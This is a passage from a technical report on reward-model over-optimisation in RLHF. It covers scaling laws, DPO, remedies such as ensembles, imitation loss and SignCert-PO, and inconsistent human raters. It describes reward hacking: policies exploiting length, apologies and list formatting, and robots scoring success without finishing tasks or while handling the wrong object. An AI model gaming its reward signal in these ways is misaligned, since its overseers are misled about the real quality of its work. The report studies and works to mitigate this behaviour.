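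More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons made little difference. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 that comes from guessing. Four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

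The threshold is unlikely to be universal. In *Bleeding Edge*, about 100 comparisons were enough, probably because the simulated rater followed a simple rule and the reward model used features from an agent that had already learned the game. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not pass the threshold much sooner than smaller ones, since this contradicted other findings at OpenAI.

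The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation, though the researchers compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. One might have expected a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance.

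A KL distance that is safe for one optimisation method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. RL moved much further in KL distance from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and its gold reward also peaked at a greater distance. Much of that distance may come from changes in wording that affect neither reward. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold reward curves looked more alike, and RL eventually reached a higher gold reward.

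KL distances also don't transfer easily from text to an agent in a house. The KL divergence for a whole attempt is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A total of 20 nats averages 0.1 nats per token over a 200-token answer, but only 0.018 nats per step over a Playhouse episode of 1,125 steps.

The results have other limits. The gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have been more alike than a reward model and a person are. The gold model always ranked the same pair the same way, unlike human raters, whose mistakes would add another source of error. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for policies that can.

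### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Methods such as DPO fit the policy directly to comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that quality still rises and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven penalty strengths to vary how far the policy moved. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

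As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates generally rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training on human preferences made their summaries worse.

Gao and colleagues' RL law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL law. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to determine which of these two formulas is right.

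The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. The result therefore need not conflict with their other finding, that policy size hardly matters.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline happens because very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one favouring the first answer over the second and one favouring the second over the first. If the starting policy gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, so the third answer can become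 almost certain even though no one has judged it.

One experiment used a small artificial task with three actions at each step and a single comparison between two sequences. During training, both sequences became less likely, and sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. An RL policy trained on a separate reward model would at least have received a score for each new sequence, even if the score was wrong.

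The language models exploited length, and the smallest model relied on it most. Correcting for length did not remove the peak and decline, so the models also exploited other simple features. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of the resulting policy.

### Apologies and other shortcuts

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of over-optimised behaviour, which the fitted curves do not show. A reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. RL made the policy apologise persistently, the rewards became inflated, and training collapsed.

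An apology may well have appeared in many good answers, for example when a chatbot politely corrected itself, without making them good. Gao and colleagues use the term causal Goodhart for this kind of error, in which selecting for a feature that merely accompanies quality does not raise quality. The apology case shows that one such flaw can be enough to ruin a training run, though a single example does not show how often reward models have them.

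Huang and colleagues also sorted 16 answers to each of 100 prompts by hand, into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They then compared the internal activations that these answers produced in a language model. The average similarity of the activations was 0.67 among the exploiting answers and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The exploiting answers therefore had something in common besides their high scores.

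A reward model that reasons before it scores may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on reward models that write out their judgements. Models that reasoned first consistently did better on validation tests than those that gave only a verdict, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the models to train policies.

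The evidence does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that optimising an imperfect score carries a structural guarantee that quality will eventually fall. In the regressional case, quality never falls, and Rafailov and colleagues' largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Whether quality falls within any realistic amount of training, and how soon, depends on the reward model's particular errors.

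### Robots that satisfy the reward model

Recent work with robots has found the same problem. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an attempt to train an agent to assemble a nut, using a general-purpose vision-language model as the reward model. The reward model received the instruction and the images so far, and returned a yes-or-no reward. It often returned a yes before the task was complete. During training, the predicted reward rose, but the agent never actually succeeded at the task.

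This differs from the curves for text, where optimisation helps before it harms. If the reward model already gives false positives for behaviour the agent can easily produce, the agent may never need to learn the task. The vision-language model had not been trained on raters' judgements of this task, so the result is more a warning about untrained judges than a test of the full method. Wu and colleagues likewise found that an untrained model's scores made robots worse at two of four tasks.

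*CriticHack* (2026) tests Robometer, Liang and colleagues' reward model for robots. Optimising a robot policy on Robometer's scores could raise both the success rate and the rate at which the robot handled the wrong object. The researchers measured both rates from the simulator's record of the scene, independently of the reward. In this report's earlier example, the agent would deliver the orange duck more often but also deliver the wrong toy more often.

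Both rates can rise if the policy turns other failures, such as dropping everything, into confident movements that sometimes end with the right object and sometimes with the wrong one. Robometer's training included successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, which should have taught it to tell these outcomes apart. It distinguished success from failure well overall, but on a drawer task its success detector reported success for a larger share of wrong-object attempts than of true successes. Robometer's standard RL procedure ends an attempt when this detector reports success, so it inherits this error.

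Gao and colleagues' method detects a fall in overall quality, but there was no such fall here. A team that tracked only the success rate would have seen the robot improve. It would have had to count each kind of failure separately to notice the problem.

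## What keeps over-optimisation in check?

Some remedies for over-optimisation limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that raters have judged. Others collect new judgements as the behaviour changes, or make the reward model and the policy updates more conservative. A team also needs tests that do not depend on the reward model to check whether the remedies work.

### Stopping sooner

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance. The penalised policies also had a higher proxy reward at the same distance, so the proxy reward overstated their quality by more.

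The researchers cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

A penalty that works like early stopping can still prevent a collapse, but a team has to choose its strength without seeing the gold reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had to raise the penalty coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation of a single reward model, and this significantly reduced performance.

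### Continued imitation as a safeguard

The Playhouse and Atari agents kept an imitation loss throughout RL. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason why such a loss can protect against exploits. Imagine an opponent who chooses the reward model after seeing the policy. The opponent wants a reward model that fits the comparisons well but scores the policy's answers $y$ low relative to the answers $y_b$ of some baseline policy. The safest policy maximises

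$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(y_b)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+L_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\eta$ sets how much the opponent cares about lowering the score. Exploits earn little here. If no rater has judged an answer, the opponent can give it a low score without fitting the comparisons any worse.

Suppose the maximum and minimum can change places. For each reward model, the best policy is then the KL-regularised solution $\pi_r$, and its reward minus the penalty is $\beta\ln Z$. The baseline answer's reward is $\beta\ln[\pi_r(y_b)/\pi_0(y_b)]+\beta\ln Z$, so subtracting it cancels $Z$:

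$$\beta\ln Z-r(y_b)=-\beta\ln\pi_r(y_b)+\beta\ln\pi_0(y_b)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy in training. What remains is an imitation loss on the baseline's answers, which the full objective adds to the preference loss of DPO:

$$L=\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi(y_b)\big]+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the only comparison favours the first over the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so the policy can still give the third answer, which no one has judged, half the time. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred answer makes the policy always give the first answer.

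Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, under these assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the candidate reward models include the true reward, with all scores between 0 and $R$.
- The comparisons cover the behaviour of the policy that the new one has to match. They need not cover bad behaviour.
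- The policy produces only answers that the starting policy could produce.
- The set of reward models is regular enough for the maximum and minimum to change places. Linear models qualify, but neural networks may not.

The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 14 when $R=1$ and 22,000 when $R=5$, so it is a poor guide to how many comparisons a team needs. The theorem covers training on a fixed set of comparisons without RL, so it supports the house agent's combined objective only by analogy. In practice, adding the imitation loss to DPO improved 7-billion-parameter chat models on two standard benchmarks.

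How well imitation protects against over-optimisation depends on what the policy imitates. Liu and colleagues trained their policy to imitate answers that raters had preferred, whereas the *Enduro* agent kept imitating a weak player.

### Asking the raters again

New judgements can correct an exploit after it appears, as they did for the Atari agents whose reward model kept learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to use new judgements by putting a 410-million-parameter language model through four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and PPO. In each round, a much larger reward model replaced the human raters and compared the latest policy's answers on 1,000 prompts.

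| Decision in each round | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Those from every round | The latest round alone, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, helped less |
| Which reward model to use | The latest one, trained on all the comparisons | Averaging the scores or weights of every round's model did no better than using the latest when each had only its own round's data |
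| Where to start the policy | The imitation-trained policy | Continuing from the previous round's policy failed |

By the fourth round, pooling provided 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so its advantage may come only from having more data. Recent judgements also helped, even without more data. After the first round, the gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats, but a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons prevented this.

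When the researchers continued training from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. Starting from a blend of old and new weights produced steady improvement but did not rescue the most over-optimised runs.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Larger reward models might change the ranking of methods, since combining the reward models from all rounds worked almost as well as pooling the data when the models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. DeepMind had already trained its tower-building agents with the method that Wolf and colleagues found best, pooling the marks and starting afresh from the cloned weights.

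### Several reward models instead of one

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same judgements, varying only the random seeds for pre-training and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate, but when two with different pre-training seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

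An ensemble uses such disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give an exploit a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give an honest answer 0.8. The exploit scores higher on the mean, 1.0 to 0.8, but lower on the minimum, 0 to 0.8. It also scores lower under the third rule, because its variance is 4 and subtracting half of that from its mean gives −1, while the honest answer has no variance and stays at 0.8.

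The researchers used a larger reward model to supply the labels and reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Best-of-n did not over-optimise with the two cautious rules, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. RL still over-optimised with the cautious rules until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model.

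Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found a smaller benefit from ensembles. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the imitation policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90%. Before taking medians or minimums, they had to add a term that fixed each reward model's arbitrary offset between prompts. Otherwise a model could give the lowest score just because it had the lowest offset.

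Ensembles of reward models fail when all their members make the same mistake. An assistant trained on an ensemble's rewards wrote lists in about half its answers, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data contained them. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong in the same way about text far from their training data.

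*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ways to reduce the computation an ensemble needs, either by having its members share most of one network or by averaging the weights of several networks. Sharing a network may make the members more likely to make the same mistakes, since different pre-training helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

### Three methods from 2026

In January, Huang and colleagues introduced R2M, which feeds the reward model the policy's internal activations as the policy changes. After each policy update, R2M trains only a small part of the reward model, which combines these activations with the reward model's own features.

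Adding R2M to the RL algorithm RLOO raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to as much as 78.6%.

R2M, however, collects no new judgements. It uses the reward model's own scores to label the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as better than the lowest-scoring one, so if an exploit scores highest, the update can reinforce it. Training on such labels can make results worse. A simpler version that trained only the scoring layer on them, without using the activations, lowered the summary win rate to 66.9%.

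In February, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed how the score itself is built:

$$r(y)=\sum_k\theta_k(y)\,\Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k(y)$ is how strongly answer $y$ shows learned feature $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight that feature has in every answer. Both are non-negative, and both are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Training pushes most of them towards zero, so a feature such as length has to predict preferences well to keep its weight.

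With 40,000 comparisons, the new reward model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test in which the worse answers were longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

The evidence that this reward model produces better policies is mixed. The paper reports that RL with it raised one Llama model's average on eight benchmarks from 62.83% to 74.98%, and another's from 55.68% to 62.25%. But the individual benchmark scores before training average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the first gain is about 7.5 points and the second is almost nothing. On the second model, four of the five alternative methods averaged higher than the new one. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, and preferred the trained policy in 51% and the starting model in 31%. That comparison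 didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so it cannot show what the new design added.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) changed the policy update and kept the reward model as it was. Its RL algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt. The difference is called the advantage, and its sign decides whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

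Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how little the reward model would have to change to reverse that sign. If $h_j$ is the list of features that the reward model's last layer receives for answer $j$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average, the smallest reversing change to the layer's weights has size

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

The update then multiplies each advantage $A_j$ by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers are both 2 units from the average and have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.3 and 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first advantage shrinks by a third. The second is multiplied by −1, so the update makes that answer less likely instead of more likely.

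The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Task and policy | Imitation | Plain RL | Ensemble | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
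| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| General requests, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| General requests, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On general requests, plain RL made both policies worse than they were after imitation training, and SignCert-PO reversed the decline. Its lead is clear for the smallest Pythia model but within the variation between runs for the largest Qwen model. BSPO, which also changes the reward model's training, beat it on summaries with Qwen 1.5B. When the KL penalty was only 0.001, quality collapsed even with SignCert-PO. The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate with the final judge, which would be expensive for a team relying on human raters.

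### Checking the agent and forecasting its behaviour

The most direct test for over-optimisation is to have people judge the current policy and keep their judgements out of training. Small declines take many judgements to detect. If tasks are independent, a team needs about 370 judged tasks per policy to distinguish a success rate of 89% from one of 84% at two standard errors. At the Playhouse's rate of 3.5 tasks per five-minute session, that takes about nine hours of live play per policy.

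A model can judge policies more cheaply than people can, but it should not be trained on the same data as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

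When a team finds an exploit, it may edit the reward model, for example by penalising length, but it usually learns the effect only after another RL run. In November 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, showed how to predict the effect first. They sample about 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. The predicted change in a feature $f$, such as the number of headings, is

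$$\Delta f\approx\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\,r_{\mathrm{new}}-r_{\mathrm{old}})$$

where the covariance is between answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ depends on the amount of training. For example, suppose four answers have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the edit changes their scores by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.5, so the policy should use fewer headings.

The researchers edited the reward model to give higher or lower scores for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and finalised their forecasts before 54 RL runs. They excluded two of the eight edits from the main analysis because the answers became extremely long. For the other six, the forecast had a consistent direction in 20 cases, and all 20 were correct after 200 steps.

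The covariance forecast also explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length. Deleting a feature from an answer and measuring the drop in score explained 50%. This second method was weak on length, explaining 7% of the change compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. If longer answers tend to contain more headings, a reward for headings also makes answers longer, and deleting the headings does not reveal this.

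Forecasts of quality became unreliable sooner. The same calculation ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward, and over the first 30 steps its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a short trial run would have favoured the wrong edits. The ranking did hold for three real upgrades to better reward models. All these results come from a single 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Other reward models supplied the gold reward, so the forecast cannot reveal a mistake that those models share.

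### Human labour and tests on embodied agents

New judgements and human evaluation are the only remedies that add information about what people want, and they are also the ones that take people's time. The others make more careful use of judgements a team already has.

| Remedy | Extra human work | Tests in games, simulated rooms or robots |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Playhouse, for the decision whether to speak |
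| Continued imitation | None if demonstrations exist | Playhouse and Atari |
| Repeated judgements | High: 66,000 more episodes for the second round of tower-building | Playhouse and Atari |
| Ensembles | None | Atari and simulated robots |
| R2M, non-negative reward model, SignCert-PO | None | None in these papers, which tested text |
| Human evaluation | About nine hours per policy in the example above | Playhouse |
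| Forecasting edits | None, but quality forecasts need a better judge | None in the paper, which tested text |

The entry for ensembles refers to Christiano and colleagues, who averaged several reward models' scores in 2017 but did not use the cautious rules.

R2M, SignCert-PO and the forecasting method all compare several answers to one prompt. Setter-replay could supply these comparisons in the Playhouse, but with a real robot someone would have to reset the scene before every attempt.

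## What happens when raters are inconsistent?

Two judgements of the same behaviour can conflict for three reasons. A rater may make a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong clip. A rater may change their mind between sessions. Or two raters may want different things. The Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish between these cases, but they affect the reward model differently and need different remedies. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which covers disagreement among people who label text, makes a related distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

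### How often raters contradict themselves and each other

Ibarz and colleagues observed that between 5% and 10% of the labels from human contractors in their Atari experiments were mistakes. They do not explain in their appendix how they identified mistakes. If they checked labels against the game's score, the figure also includes cases where a contractor deliberately disagreed with the score, for example by penalising a death.

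*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own choices. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more consistent, but the researchers then tested their reward model only on the clear preferences.

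To compare this with the Atari figure, suppose that each person has a fixed preference in each pair and answers against it with probability $e$ each time. The two answers match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which is 0.68 when $e=0.2$. One answer in five would then be wrong, at least twice the rate in Atari. This estimate may be too high, because a switch to "about the same" also counts as a change.

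Some raters may have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have switched between two reasonable standards. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the study illustrates how people contradict themselves but doesn't measure how often they do.

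Different people disagree even more. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of these pairs, excluding pairs where everyone was nearly neutral. In HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, the figure was 24%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

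Slips could cause some of this disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If all four raters had the same preferences and each independently erred 10% of the time, this would happen in only about 2.4% of such pairs, but at an error rate of 20% the figure would be about 11%. Raters who change their minds as often as the ten participants did could therefore produce the whole effect.

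Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by reading the disputed pairs. Answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In about a fifth, the request was ambiguous and each answer fitted a sensible reading of it. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers inferred these causes themselves and agreed only moderately, but most of the disagreements seem to come from taste or ambiguity.

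### What slips do to the learned scores

Let $P$ be the probability that a rater really prefers attempt A to attempt B, and $e$ the probability that a slip reverses the label. The share of labels that favour A is

$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P$$

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels learns a score gap of $\ln[P'/(1-P')]$. For example, a true gap of 2 gives $P=0.881$. If slips reverse 10% of the labels, $P'$ is 0.805 and the learned gap is 1.42.

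| True gap | Learned gap, 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 2.14 | 1.36 |

The reward model still ranks options correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the gaps between their rewards shrink. Large gaps shrink most, because even if every rater prefers A to B, a fraction $e$ of the labels will favour B. The learned gap therefore cannot exceed $\ln[(1-e)/e]$, which is 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong.

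Inconsistent raters can change what the agent does, even when the reward model still ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose a safe plan always earns a reward of 2, while a risky plan earns 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, for a higher average of 2.5. With 10% of labels flipped, the learned reward is 1.42 for the safe plan and averages 1.07 for the risky one, so the agent learns to choose the safe plan.

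Ibarz and colleagues allowed for slips when they trained the reward model. In the loss, they replaced the predicted probability $P$ with

$$P_e=0.9P+0.05$$

The reward model is fitted on the assumption that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so the assumed rate of wrong labels is 5%, the bottom of the observed range. If 5% of labels are wrong, the model can recover the true reward gaps. If 10% are wrong, it corrects only part of the error, learning a gap of 2 as 1.65 and a gap of 5 as 2.73.

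The correction also limits the effect of any single label. If the reward model scores clip A 5 points above clip B and the rater picks B by mistake, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.99 without the correction and 0.11 with it. But a correct label that contradicts a confident score has the same small effect. If the agent has found an exploit that the reward model scores highly, the model may need more labels to correct that score.

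### Why mistakes ruined *Montezuma's Revenge*

To isolate the effect of labelling mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues used a program in place of the human rater and varied the share of its labels that were wrong. Mistakes at the rates they had seen in people did little harm in most of the nine games but serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which partly explains why the agent failed there with human labels.

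In a game with rare rewards, most pairs of clips are ties. If 1% of clips contain a reward, only about 135 of 6,800 pairs have exactly one rewarded clip, and the model can learn what earns points only from these. If raters also mistakenly pick a winner in 5% of the ties, they add about 330 false preferences, more than twice the number of informative ones. These errors are random, so they would cancel out in a large enough dataset, but in a small one the model may learn to reward scenery that happened to appear in the winning clips. In a game such as *Pong*, where points are frequent, true preferences far outnumber false ones.

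Ibarz and colleagues do not identify *Private Eye* as sensitive to labelling mistakes, perhaps because training on comparisons made the agent worse at the game even when the labels were correct.

### One rater per episode in the Playhouse

Episodes in the Playhouse data had an average of 1.2 raters each, so the data rarely show whether a second rater would have agreed. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one exception, an episode that six people marked.

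The method relies on the number of judgements to outweigh raters' mistakes. If the reward model is trained on 100 similar moments in which the agent picks up the requested duck, and raters mark each one wrongly 10% of the time, about 90 of the marks will be positive, give or take 3. The model can therefore learn that picking up the duck is progress without a second rating of any single moment.

Collecting more marks does not reveal why they conflict, however. If 70 of 100 similar moments have positive marks, every rater may be unsure, or 70% of raters may approve and 30% may object every time. This is probably less of a problem in the Playhouse than for a chatbot, because the Playhouse raters judged progress towards a stated instruction, which leaves less room for taste. Raters can still disagree if the instruction is to put a cup "near" someone.

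### One score for two groups

Suppose a robot can lay a table quickly or carefully. For 60% of raters, the quick attempt is worth 3 points more than the careful one. For the other 40%, the careful attempt is worth 3 points more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of each group choose their favourite 95.3% of the time, so the share of all labels that favour the quick attempt is

$$0.6\times0.953+0.4\times0.047=0.59$$

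A single reward model fits this share with a gap of $\ln(0.59/0.41)=0.37$, which describes a population with a mild preference for speed. But everyone in this example has a strong preference, and 40% of them want the opposite. More labels from the same population only make the estimate of 0.37 more precise.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the small lead. If the cloned policy works quickly half the time and training uses a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy makes the robot work quickly 97% of the time, even though 41% of raters dislike this.

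Asking the same person about a pair twice would reveal the two groups, but adding a second rater for every pair would not. In this example, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, just as often as they would if everyone shared a single mild preference. But people in the two groups repeat their own choice 91% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a shared mild preference. A team therefore needs to record who gave each label and repeat some of the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge an item twice.

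### More raters or more pairs?

Assigning three raters to each pair and taking the majority vote corrects most slips. If each rater errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But when raters want different things, a majority vote makes the reward model more one-sided. In the table-laying example, the vote of three random raters raises the fitted gap from 0.37 to 0.55, and larger panels raise it further.

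Training on every vote instead of the majority avoids this exaggeration, but a fixed labelling budget may be better spent on new pairs than on more votes per pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer. They compared 5,000 prompts with ten labels each against 50,000 prompts with one label each.

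With ten labels, a model can learn to predict the observed share directly. With one label $y$, which is either 0 or 1, the researchers used RL and rewarded the model's prediction $p$ by

$$R=1-(p-y)^2$$

If 70% of people prefer an answer, the average reward is highest when the model predicts $p=0.7$. The model can therefore learn how divided people are even though each training example contains only one verdict.

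Single labels gave a lower mean squared error in the predicted share than ten labels per prompt, at 0.076 versus 0.097 for the language model Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 versus 0.114 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the two approaches also used different training algorithms, and with another reward formula, single labels did worse than ten on Qwen. The labels came from an AI model instructed to answer as various invented people. The results therefore give some support to DeepMind's choice of many episodes with few raters each, but they are not direct evidence about human labels.

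### Removing doubtful labels

Another approach is to find labels that are probably wrong and discard or correct them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, and language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-verified examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without human help. One method kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified labels and with at least one other automatic judge.

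In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. Human checking raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw guidance for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a separate comparison, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points.

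The researchers also trained a version on discarded pairs with the labels reversed. This raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the discarded labels must have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards. Several of those benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where one answer really is better, so the gain is weaker evidence about labels on matters of taste.

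### What a filter can remove

Filtering labels by agreement removes minority views along with mistakes. Suppose a team fits a reward model to the table-laying labels and discards every label that contradicts the model. This removes 41% of the labels, about 93% of which are sincere choices by people who wanted the robot to be careful. The remaining labels would look perfectly consistent because they all favour speed, and refitting the model to them would push the reward gap up without limit.

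Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement among raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that teams should remove labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction, but keep legitimate differences of opinion. They also want teams to choose raters who reflect the intended users and to publish each rater's labels.

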